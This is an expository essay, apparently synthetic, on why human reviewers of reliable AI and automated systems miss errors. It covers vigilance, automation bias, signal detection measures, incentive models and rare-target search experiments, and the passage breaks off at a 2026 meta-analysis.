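# Training and maintaining skeptical operators for highly reliable AI systems

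## The operator's task and how it is measured

An operator is a person who monitors or checks an automated system and can question or overrule it. Pilots do this for autopilots, control-room staff for chemical plants, and now many office workers for AI. For example, a reviewer at an insurance company might check 400 AI-written claim decisions a day. If about one in a thousand is seriously wrong, the reviewer sees one every two or three days, or about 100 among the 100,000 decisions in a 250-day working year.

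When a reviewer approves a wrong decision, the cause may be a failure of attention, skill or willingness. The reviewer may have skimmed the page without taking it in. They may have read every line but lacked the skill to see that the policy covered the claim. Or they may have seen the error and felt fairly sure of it, but approved the decision anyway because a rejection means a form and a talk with the manager, and their last five rejections turned out to be mistaken. The company records all three cases the same way, as a wrong decision that was approved, but they need different remedies. Shorter shifts may help a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, but they won't help one who lacks the skill to spot the error.

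Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on law, philosophy and psychology to propose a similar framework. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power (such as a working stop button), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see a risk and what would avert it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Attention falls under self-control, and their example is a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's attention drifts. Skill falls mostly under epistemic access and willingness under intentions. They also suggest that making operators answer for their decisions may keep them alert, but that an operator who has to file a report after every override may let the output stand if they have no good explanation ready. These effects are hypothesized, since the paper is conceptual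 and reports no measurements.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise treat willingness to intervene as separate from noticing and interpreting signs of trouble, and point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. In a report on human oversight of automated decisions, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists several wrong assumptions, including that operators know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they will have fitting intentions.

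### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that good automation makes the operator's job harder goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator gets the tasks the designers could not automate, and also has to monitor the rest and take over when it fails.

Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens in what they are watching. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

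Taking over is also hard because manual skills fade without use. A once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and will have to take over when the process is behaving most unusually. Knowledge fades too, and it grows only when people act on it and see what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran a process by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which later generations of operators would not have.

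The hardest of Bainbridge's ironies is that a company installs a system because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator cannot follow the computation in real time and can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve one. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the same concern about AI, arguing that each jump in capability increases the skill an overseer needs while removing the practice that would build it.

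"Impossible" is probably too strong. Checking is sometimes easier than doing, and a reviewer who could not have written a claim decision may still notice that it cites a clause the policy does not contain. The paper also reports no experiment of Bainbridge's own, and it explains how the problem can arise without estimating its size. The insurance reviewer has one advantage over a pilot, because a doubtful claim can wait until the next day. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers.

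Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

### The names of the failures

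Researchers call the decline in detection during continuous watching the vigilance decrement. For example, a guard watching camera screens may spot a figure at the fence in the first ten minutes but miss the same figure an hour later. They use complacency to mean checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A pharmacist who stops checking a dispensing machine after a year of perfect counts is complacent if a miscount could kill someone, but a clerk can reasonably stop checking a machine that counts paper clips because a miscount would do little harm.

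Automation bias is giving a system's advice too much weight relative to other evidence, as when a doctor has a lab result that contradicts the software's diagnosis but accepts the diagnosis anyway. It leads to errors of omission and commission. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a nurse walks past a patient in visible distress because the bedside monitor is silent. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as navigation directions that lead a driver into a closed road. Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after a system has taken over the task, as when a bookkeeper who has used accounting software for ten years can no longer reconcile a ledger by hand and therefore can't tell when the software is wrong.

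These categories overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training, and cite evidence that people who have met a system's errors in training get better at identifying them later. They can both be right if practice on the system's actual mistakes has a different effect from a warning not to trust it too much.

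### Signal detection theory

Researchers mostly measure this with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

The idea is that every item gives the operator some impression of wrongness. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but there is overlap, since some sound decisions look odd and some bad ones look fine. The operator objects whenever the impression passes a threshold. Objecting to a faulty item is a hit and passing it is a miss, while objecting to a sound item is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the operator flags. Two numbers follow from them:

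d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator can tell faulty items from sound ones, regardless of how readily they object. A d′ of zero means they cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the operator demands before objecting. It is zero for an operator who has no bias toward objecting or accepting, and a higher value means fewer objections. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard the separation of the two as the theory's main contribution to psychology, because the hit rate and the percentage of correct answers each depend on both.

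Suppose the insurance reviewer flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the sound ones. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and c is about 0.22. That is decent performance, but the reviewer sends back 40 sound decisions a day and catches one real error every three days or so, so fewer than one objection in a hundred is right. Colleagues grumble, and the reviewer grows more careful about objecting, until the false-alarm rate is down to 2%, or eight a day.

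The reviewer's ability hasn't changed, so d′ is still 2.12. Since z(2%) is about −2.05, z(hit rate) must be about 0.07, which corresponds to a hit rate of 53%. The criterion has risen from 0.22 to 0.99. The reviewer now misses 47 bad decisions a year instead of 20, although the change looks like an improvement to the colleagues.

Other changes in a reviewer affect the measurements differently. The table also includes a reviewer who has lost some skill and one who keeps the original skill but reads only every second decision and approves the rest unread.

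| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors missed per year | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 20 | 40 |
| Demands more evidence | 53% | 2% | 2.12 | 0.99 | 47 | 8 |
| Has lost some skill | 65% | 20% | 1.23 | 0.23 | 35 | 80 |
| Reads every second decision | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 | 60 | 20 |

The reviewer who reads half the decisions shows a lower d′ and a higher c, although they are as good as ever at spotting a bad decision when they read it. So the two measures do not cleanly separate attention, skill and willingness to object. To isolate attention, a researcher needs more data, such as the time spent on each page or a record of where the operator looked. (Bainbridge already mentions a proposal to have computers monitor operators' eye movements.) A researcher also cannot tell from c whether an operator has become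 harder to convince that a decision is bad, or is convinced but keeps quiet. Comparing a private confidence rating on every item with the objections the operator actually makes would help to distinguish the two.

Quality-control inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in criterion, and the remedies based on that finding would fail if sensitivity had dropped instead.

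The theory's assumptions are weak in ways that matter for rare errors. The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if impressions from faulty and sound items both follow normal curves with the same spread. Equal spread is doubtful in many tasks and may well be wrong for AI output, where some errors are glaring and others nearly invisible. The equal-spread assumption can be tested with graded ratings but not with plain approve-or-reject verdicts.

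Small numbers also make d′ hard to estimate. The insurance reviewer sees about eight bad decisions a month. If they catch all eight, the hit rate is 100%, and both its z value and d′ are infinite. The most common fix is to count the result as 7.5 out of 8, which gives a finite but not very trustworthy estimate. A worse problem outside experiments is that nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed.

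The percentage of correct verdicts is not a useful measure, because a reviewer who approves everything unopened is right 99.9% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that identical overall results among people who work with AI support can hide different thresholds and patterns of error.

### Objecting in the right cases

How often a reviewer objects is a poor measure of skepticism. Someone who sends back every tenth decision at random objects about as often as the reviewer at the start of the example, but catches 10 errors a year instead of 80. Training should aim for the kind of skepticism that raises d′. With a d′ of 2.12, the reviewer could catch 95 of the 100 errors by objecting more often, but would also send back about 32% of sound decisions, or some 126 a day. With a d′ of 3, they could catch 83 errors while sending back only 2% of sound decisions.

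*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and reaches a compatible result. Better discrimination between good and bad advice raises accuracy. Where the AI is more accurate than the person, leaning towards acceptance also helps, and a general habit of rejecting advice lowers accuracy. However, the model weights all mistakes equally, whereas wrongly refusing a valid claim does more harm than taking a needless second look. Some lean towards objecting may therefore be right, and how much depends on the prevalence of errors (the share of checked items that contain one) and on the harm each kind of mistake does.

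Telling people to be more skeptical probably shifts their threshold for rejecting work without much improving their ability to tell flawed work from sound. The closest evidence comes from juries. Stanislaw and Todorov cite analyses in which instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar prediction about the oversight of AI recommendations. It suggests that a longer display of procedural steps may lead people to doubt more, and so reject more correct work, without making flawed work easier to distinguish.

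In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later traced part of the disagreement to different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold, and to recheck the ones they had marked using a high threshold. The insurance reviewer could likewise mark anything that looks odd, then send back only what still looks wrong on a second look. The second look has to add information, such as the policy file, which can raise d′, because rereading the same letter more suspiciously mostly lowers c.

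## Theory: why checking declines as errors become rare

Operators who object less often as errors become rare may be responding correctly. Signal detection theory gives how much evidence operators should require before objecting if they want to minimize the expected harm from missed errors and false alarms, and this amount rises as errors become rarer. An operator who followed this standard would therefore catch a smaller share of errors in a more reliable system, even without growing tired or bored.

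### The best criterion

Suppose a share p of the items is faulty, and an item gives the operator an impression of strength x. The operator should object when passing the item has a higher expected cost than objecting to it:

p × f(x | faulty) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × f(x | sound) × cost of a false alarm

Here f(x | faulty) and f(x | sound) are the heights of the two normal curves at x, which show how common that impression is among faulty and among sound items. Dividing the first height by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The operator should object when this ratio exceeds a threshold β, where

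ln β = ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the curves have the same spread and their centers lie d′ apart, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a distance c above the midpoint is d′ × c. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln β / d′

For an operator with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally costly, this gives:

| Prevalence | ln β | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
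|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

When errors are rare, a hit rate of 10% can reflect the best criterion rather than negligence. If 100 of 10,000 items are wrong, the operator with the best criterion misses 90 errors and raises 5 false alarms, for a total of 95 mistakes. An operator who kept c at zero would miss only 16 errors but raise about 1,570 false alarms.

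Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm and 1% of items are wrong, the two logarithms cancel, so the best criterion returns to zero and the operator catches 84% of errors. Keeping the criterion at 2.30 would nearly triple the expected harm.

By the same formula, if one decision in a thousand is wrong and d′ is 2.12, the insurance reviewer's original criterion of 0.22 is best when a miss costs about 630 times as much as a false alarm. The stricter criterion of 0.99, adopted after colleagues complained, is best when a miss costs about 120 times as much. If a needless recheck takes $10 of staff time, a miss would have to cost about $6,300 to justify the original criterion and about $1,200 to justify the stricter one. Without an estimate of that cost, the company can't tell whether the reviewer has become too reluctant to object.

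### Costs and prevalence as the operator sees them

Operators can act only on the costs and prevalence they perceive. Suppose again that 1% of items are wrong and a miss costs the company 99 times as much as a false alarm, but the company traces only one miss in twenty back to the operator. For the operator, a miss is then about as bad as five false alarms. The operator's best criterion is 1.5, and they catch 31% of errors instead of 84%.

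Underestimating prevalence has a similar effect. An operator who shares the company's view of the costs but believes errors are ten times rarer than they are sets the criterion at 1.16 and catches 44% of errors.

This belief can reinforce itself, because operators learn about prevalence largely from the errors they catch. An operator might count only those errors and adjust the criterion to match. If operators who do this weigh misses and false alarms as the company does, little harm follows, and their hit rate settles at about 82%. If the company traces only one miss in twenty back to them, they start by catching 31% of errors, so errors look less than a third as common as they are. They raise the criterion and catch 14%, then 7%, and detection keeps falling toward zero. This happens even though they are fully attentive and have lost no skill. Telling them the true error rate might help.

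### What an automated pre-check leaves behind

Many organizations run an automated check before the human one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are wrong and the pre-check finds and corrects 90 of them. The operator now sees one error in a thousand items instead of one in a hundred. The pre-check missed the ten remaining errors, and some may be hard for a person to find too, such as a well-written claim letter that is wrong only because of a fact in another file.

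The table below assumes that a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, that d′ is 2 unless stated otherwise, and that the pre-check raises no false alarms.

| Arrangement | Errors that get through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 16 | 1,571 |
| Pre-check alone | 10 | 0 |
| Both, operator keeps the old criterion | 1.6 | 1,585 |
| Both, operator adopts the best criterion for rarer errors | 5.6 | 155 |
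| Both, best criterion, and the remaining errors are harder to spot (d′ = 1) | 9.6 | 25 |

A company that multiplies the two miss rates expects 1.6 errors to get through. It gets 5.6 if the operator adapts to the lower prevalence, and 9.6 if the remaining errors are also harder to spot. In the last case, the operator finds about one error per 29,000 items.

The drop in d′ is an assumption. d′ could rise instead, because a rule-based pre-check may miss absurdities that any person would notice. If d′ were 3 for the remaining errors, only about 2.3 would get through. So a company should find out which errors its pre-check misses before relying on a person to catch them.

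### When less checking is complacency

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor industrial plants, defined complacency as checking an automated system less often than an ideal operator would, and skepticism as checking it more often. Even an ideal operator looks away at times, because each check takes time from other tasks. Moray therefore argued that researchers have to work out the ideal rate of checking before they call operators complacent, and cannot do so merely because operators check less or miss a fault.

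In a simple cost model, each check costs k, faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and an undetected fault costs h per hour. An operator who checks every T hours finds a fault on average T/2 hours after it starts, so the cost per hour is k/T + λhT/2. This is lowest when T = √(2k/(λh)). If a check costs 1 unit, an undetected fault costs 50 units an hour and a fault arises every 100 hours, the operator should check every 2 hours. If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval grows to 20 hours.

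Even an operator who checks at the best times will miss some faults. Someone who checks every two hours misses three quarters of the faults that clear by themselves after half an hour.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this approach to a flight simulation in which people had several tasks, one of them automated. Under its cost function, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the simple model above. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. However, they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they grew complacent.

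Because the two models differ, a charge of complacency can depend on which cost function the analyst chooses. Accident investigators who want to show that a controller checked too rarely likewise need to know the failure rate and the costs as people understood them before the accident, along with the controller's other duties. They also need to decide whose costs count, because an operator may check as often as their own rewards justify and still check too rarely for the company.

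### Paying people to check

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied this conflict of interest in a 2025 paper on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. A company wants its workers to check AI output, but rewarding careful checking becomes more expensive as the AI improves. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the company may then delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

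Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches an AI error with probability q(e), so the final output is right with probability 1 − p + p × q(e). The company can observe whether outputs are right, but not the worker's effort.

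Suppose the company pays a reward R for each correct output. A little extra effort raises the worker's expected pay by R × p × q′(e) per unit of effort, where q′(e) is the rate at which detection improves with effort. The worker stops adding effort when the extra pay is no longer worth the extra trouble. Because the extra pay is proportional to p, R must grow in proportion to 1/p to keep effort the same.

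Yin and colleagues illustrate the model with a worker for whom q(e) = e and effort costs ½e². This worker chooses e = R × p. To get the worker to catch 80% of AI errors, the company has to pay 8 units per correct output when the AI errs once in 10 items, 80 when it errs once in 100, and 800 when it errs once in 1,000. The effort costs the worker only 0.32 units in every case. The company pays nearly all the money for outputs that the AI got right by itself. Spot checks don't help, because a company that checks and rewards only a tenth of the outputs has to make each reward ten times as large.

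More complicated pay schemes can slow this growth. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay still increases without limit under any scheme in which pay rises with accuracy, but the minimum they derive grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, that minimum triples as the AI goes from one error in a hundred to one in a million, while the pay required under a scheme that pays per correct output rises 10,000-fold.

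How far the paradox applies in practice depends on several assumptions, including that pay cannot be negative. If the company could fine workers, it could offer 0.48 units per item and charge 80 for each wrong output when the AI errs once in 100 items. The worker would pay an average of 0.16 per item in fines and keep 0.32, which just covers the effort. With one AI error in 1,000 items, the fine would have to be 800 units, over 1,600 times the pay for an item, and few people would accept such a contract.

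The company could also pay a bonus for a long record of correct outputs. With one AI error in 100 items, a bonus of about 98 units for 100 correct outputs in a row would produce the same effort at an expected cost of about 0.80 units per item, rather than 80. The expected cost per item grows without limit only when the number of items is fixed, so the company could avoid this by lengthening the record as errors become rarer. But it would have to find out whether every output was right, and a worker who learned they had already lost the bonus through one mistake would have no financial reason to keep checking.

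A company may also be able to observe some of a reviewer's effort, since software can record how long the reviewer keeps a page open and which files they consult. A company that could pay for effort directly would need only 0.32 units per item. But people can keep a page open without reading it, much as the operators Bainbridge described could log numbers without noticing them.

The model also treats AI errors as equally likely on every item, so the worker cannot tell where to look. Suppose that 90% of the errors fall in a recognizable 5% of the items. If the AI errs once in 100 items overall, the error rate in that group is 18%, and a reward of about 4.4 units per correct output is enough to motivate checking those items. This is why the Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

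Finally, people have reasons other than money for checking carefully. The Wharton summary says that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That seems right for people who check for the satisfaction of catching errors, since they will catch fewer, but it is less clear for people who take pride in careful work whether or not they find anything.

There is some evidence that effort falls. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which recruiters who received better AI predictions about job candidates spent less time on the résumés and judged applications less accurately than recruiters who received worse predictions. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters. The experiment varied the quality of the AI but not the pay, so it supports the claim that better AI reduces effort but doesn't show that higher pay would restore it.

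*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows that a company that needs human effort may rationally invest less in its AI's reliability. The case for doing so is often weak, though, because a less reliable AI can let through more errors even when someone checks its work. An AI that errs once in 1,000 items lets through one error per 1,000 if nobody checks it, while an AI that errs once in 100 lets through 1.6 per 1,000 if a reviewer catches 84% of its errors.

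Another option is to make operators legally liable for the harm an AI causes. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model this in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* and find that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. Operators in their paper are the parties that deploy an AI, not its developers, so a liable company would still have to motivate its own reviewers.

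Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. In their example, planting errors in 5% of items and paying a bonus of 16 units leads the worker to catch 80% of errors, at an expected cost of 0.64 units per item. The worker's incentive to check no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. The scheme works only if workers cannot recognize planted errors without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. Their experiments use real survey and protein data but rely on assumptions about how workers respond to pay, so they do not test whether people would behave this way.

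### Overruling a system that is right

Poor oversight can also mean overruling the system too often. Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues addressed this in a 2025 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems* on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to suboptimal performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, cites the paper for the finding that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone. The article attributes this to people overriding correct advice because they want to contribute, underestimate how good the system is, and trust human judgment more than a machine's.

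Signal detection theory shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all items are faulty, an aid classifies 95% of all items correctly, and a person with a d′ of 2 gets 84% right alone. When the aid flags an item, the chance of a fault is 95%, so the person's best criterion falls to −1.47 and they should overrule the aid only if the item strongly seems sound. When the aid passes an item, the best criterion rises to +1.47.

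*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes an earlier proposal that people shift their criterion in the right direction after an aid's verdict, but not far enough. The table shows the effect of shifting only halfway, assuming the person's impressions are independent of the aid's errors.

| Use of the aid | Correct verdicts | Aid errors that the person corrects |
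|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 95% | 0% |
| Shifts the criterion fully | 96% | 32% |
| Shifts it halfway | 94% | 60% |
| Ignores the aid | 84% | 84% |

The person who shifts halfway does slightly worse than the aid alone, which is consistent with Rieger and colleagues' argument. But that person corrects nearly twice as many of the aid's errors as the person who uses it optimally. Shifting halfway therefore counts as poor performance only if misses and false alarms are about equally harmful.

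Assuming independence is also optimistic. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, radiologists in a large study overlooked how much the AI's information overlapped with their own. When both reach the same conclusion from the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

Experiments suggest that people fall further short of the best use of an aid as the aid becomes more reliable. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues gave 127 people a detection task with and without an aid, and compared their results with those of an optimal strategy. People fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time still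 improved people's ability to tell signals from noise.

People can also check too little and still overrule the AI too often. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the precision of their own information.

Theory cannot establish how large these departures are, or which will have the largest effect in a given job. If people adjusted only halfway to low prevalence, an operator with a d′ of 2 and equal costs would catch 44% of errors at a prevalence of 1%, rather than the 10% that full, optimal adjustment would give. Fatigue could lower that figure, but the formulas treat d′ as constant and leave out time, so they predict the same performance in the fourth hour of a watch as in the first minute.

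## Laboratory experiments on long watches and rare targets

Operators can miss a larger share of errors when they have been watching for a long time or when errors are rare. The two conditions usually occur together in real jobs, so the effect of one is easily mistaken for the effect of the other. Psychologists have separated them in the laboratory by varying how long people watch and how often there is anything to find.

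### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review. Mackworth built a test that reproduced only the dull central task of the job. A black pointer moved around a blank dial in small jumps, about one a second. Around 12 times in half an hour it made a double jump, and the watcher had to press a button. A watch usually lasted two hours.

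Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Later experiments showed a similar pattern. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, puts most of the decline in the first 15 minutes, with performance leveling off over the next 30 to 90 minutes.

Mackworth also looked for things that affected performance. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) recounts that short breaks restored it, a small dose of amphetamine helped, and having to listen for a phone call as well made it worse. Telling people how they were doing also helped.

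Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Resource theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, while underload theories hold that it is so dull that attention wanders. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories had trouble explaining why people find these tasks tiring and stressful. Later versions built around mind-wandering explain this better. A third account, resource-control theory, proposes that the supply of attention stays the same but people gradually lose control over where it goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control decline together, but describes the debate as open and resource depletion as the predominant view.

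The disagreement matters in practice because a depleted operator needs rest, while a bored one may need more to do. Mackworth's breaks can't show which explanation is right, since a break provides both rest and a change from the task.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) are particularly pessimistic. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, they argue that attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot raise, and they cite a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, health care, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguard work. Even experienced meditators eventually decline. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decline but do not eliminate it.

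Sharpe and colleagues concede that the evidence does not prove a hard ceiling and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate. They also rely on very large effect sizes (a partial η² above 0.70), but overstate what these show when they conclude that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. Partial η² in these designs leaves out stable differences between people, so it can be very high even when everyone's detection drops by only a few points.

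### Do airport screeners need a break after 20 minutes?

EU rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They then take a 10-minute break or rotate to another position, such as searching bags by hand. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) reports that the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research, citing only a conversation with an airport security expert. American screeners had a 30-minute limit, and Speed and colleagues found its origin unclear too.

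There are good reasons to doubt that Mackworth's results apply to screeners. Someone who glances away from the clock at the wrong moment misses the signal for good. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 vigilance studies, no signal lasted longer than a second and a half. But a suitcase stays on the screen until the screener makes a decision, and the screener can stop the belt or run it backwards. Screeners also have to decide on every bag, and they find forbidden liquids fairly often even if they never see a bomb.

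Buser and two colleagues had 71 professional screeners inspect images for an hour on two occasions some weeks apart. One group took a 10-minute break every 20 minutes, while the other worked straight through. Sensitivity did not fall in either group, and breaks made no difference to detection. But the screeners without breaks reported more distress, which might matter over months of such shifts.

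A four-month trial at a European airport followed, in which one group could screen for up to an hour. People in that group chose to stop after about 35 minutes on average, and the share of planted test threats they caught fell with time only when they worked through images quickly. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar drop of two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only among people inspecting more than 5.4 images a minute.

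Buser suggests that airports could consider extending sessions to 30 or 40 minutes. That seems reasonable for screeners who can stop when they like, but the trial probably makes long sessions look better than they are. Anyone who felt tired could leave, so the data from the later minutes come disproportionately from people who felt fine, and results might be worse if screeners had to stay for the full hour.

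Results from other inspection jobs are mixed. Speed and colleagues cite one study in which people searching for noxious weeds from the air got worse over several hours, and another in which inspectors testing metal with electric currents showed no change over four hours. They also report a 1980s observation that inspectors at work often search for only 5 to 15 minutes before another duty interrupts them, so real jobs may already include the breaks that laboratory tasks leave out.

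The insurance reviewer from the earlier example is more like the screener than the radar operator, because a claim letter doesn't vanish after a second. Someone who watches an automated process and has to step in at the right moment is more like a participant in Mackworth's clock experiment.

### Fatigue or learning?

Some of what looks like fatigue may be people learning that targets are rare. In Buser's hour-long laboratory sessions, half of the bags contained a threat in one session and one in eight did in the other. The experimenters told the screeners which rate to expect, but the screeners' criterion still shifted between the first 20 minutes and the second. It fell when threats were common and rose when they were rare, then remained stable.

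In the low-prevalence session, people raised fewer false alarms as time went on, but their ability to tell a dangerous bag from a harmless one did not decline. They had been told how rare threats would be, but they fully adjusted to that rarity only after some experience with the bags. A supervisor might have mistaken the change for fatigue and given them a break.

Learning may not explain everything. In a study by Ghylin and colleagues, professional screeners worked four one-hour blocks. By the fourth hour they were faster, caught fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms, but their measured sensitivity had not dropped. Rubinstein proposed that this pattern occurs because people adopt a stricter threshold to save effort. People often adopt a stricter threshold in classic vigilance tasks too, but their sensitivity generally also falls.

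So before shortening shifts because the hit rate has fallen, an employer should check whether false alarms have fallen too.

### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner isolated the effect of rarity in a 2005 paper in *Nature*. They asked ordinary volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects, which overlapped somewhat like the contents of a suitcase. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the displays contained one, they missed 30%. In a 2007 version with X-ray images of baggage, people missed 20% of threats when threats were common and 46% when they were rare.

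This is the low-prevalence effect, which researchers have since found in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Experts show it too. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), specialists in reading mammograms missed more than twice as many cancers at the low prevalence of normal clinical work as in a test where half the cases had cancer.

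According to Wolfe, people change two thresholds when targets are rare. They demand more evidence before reporting a target (the criterion), and they spend less time searching before deciding that nothing is there (the quitting threshold).

A third possible cause is that people sometimes press "absent" out of habit and see the target just afterward. Fleck and Mitroff suspected this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), and gave half of their 20 participants a key for reversing the previous answer.

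| Prevalence | Misses, no correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People used the correction key almost entirely to fix misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not raise the miss rate in searches that people can correct. That conclusion is too strong, because the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, and an experiment with ten people per group could easily fail to detect a real increase of that size. Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Still, an undo button is easy to add and worth giving to someone who clicks "approve" 400 times a day.

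In this experiment, false alarms without the correction key fell from 0.70% at 50% prevalence to 0.06% at 2%. If we take the group averages at face value, the signal detection measure d′ was 3.74 when tools were common and 3.73 when they were rare, while the other measure, c, rose from 0.59 to 1.37. These figures suggest that people became much more reluctant to report a tool but no worse at recognizing one.

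### The 2026 meta-analysis

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, tested whether this holds generally. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition in which 40–60% of displays contained a target and one in which 1–30% did.

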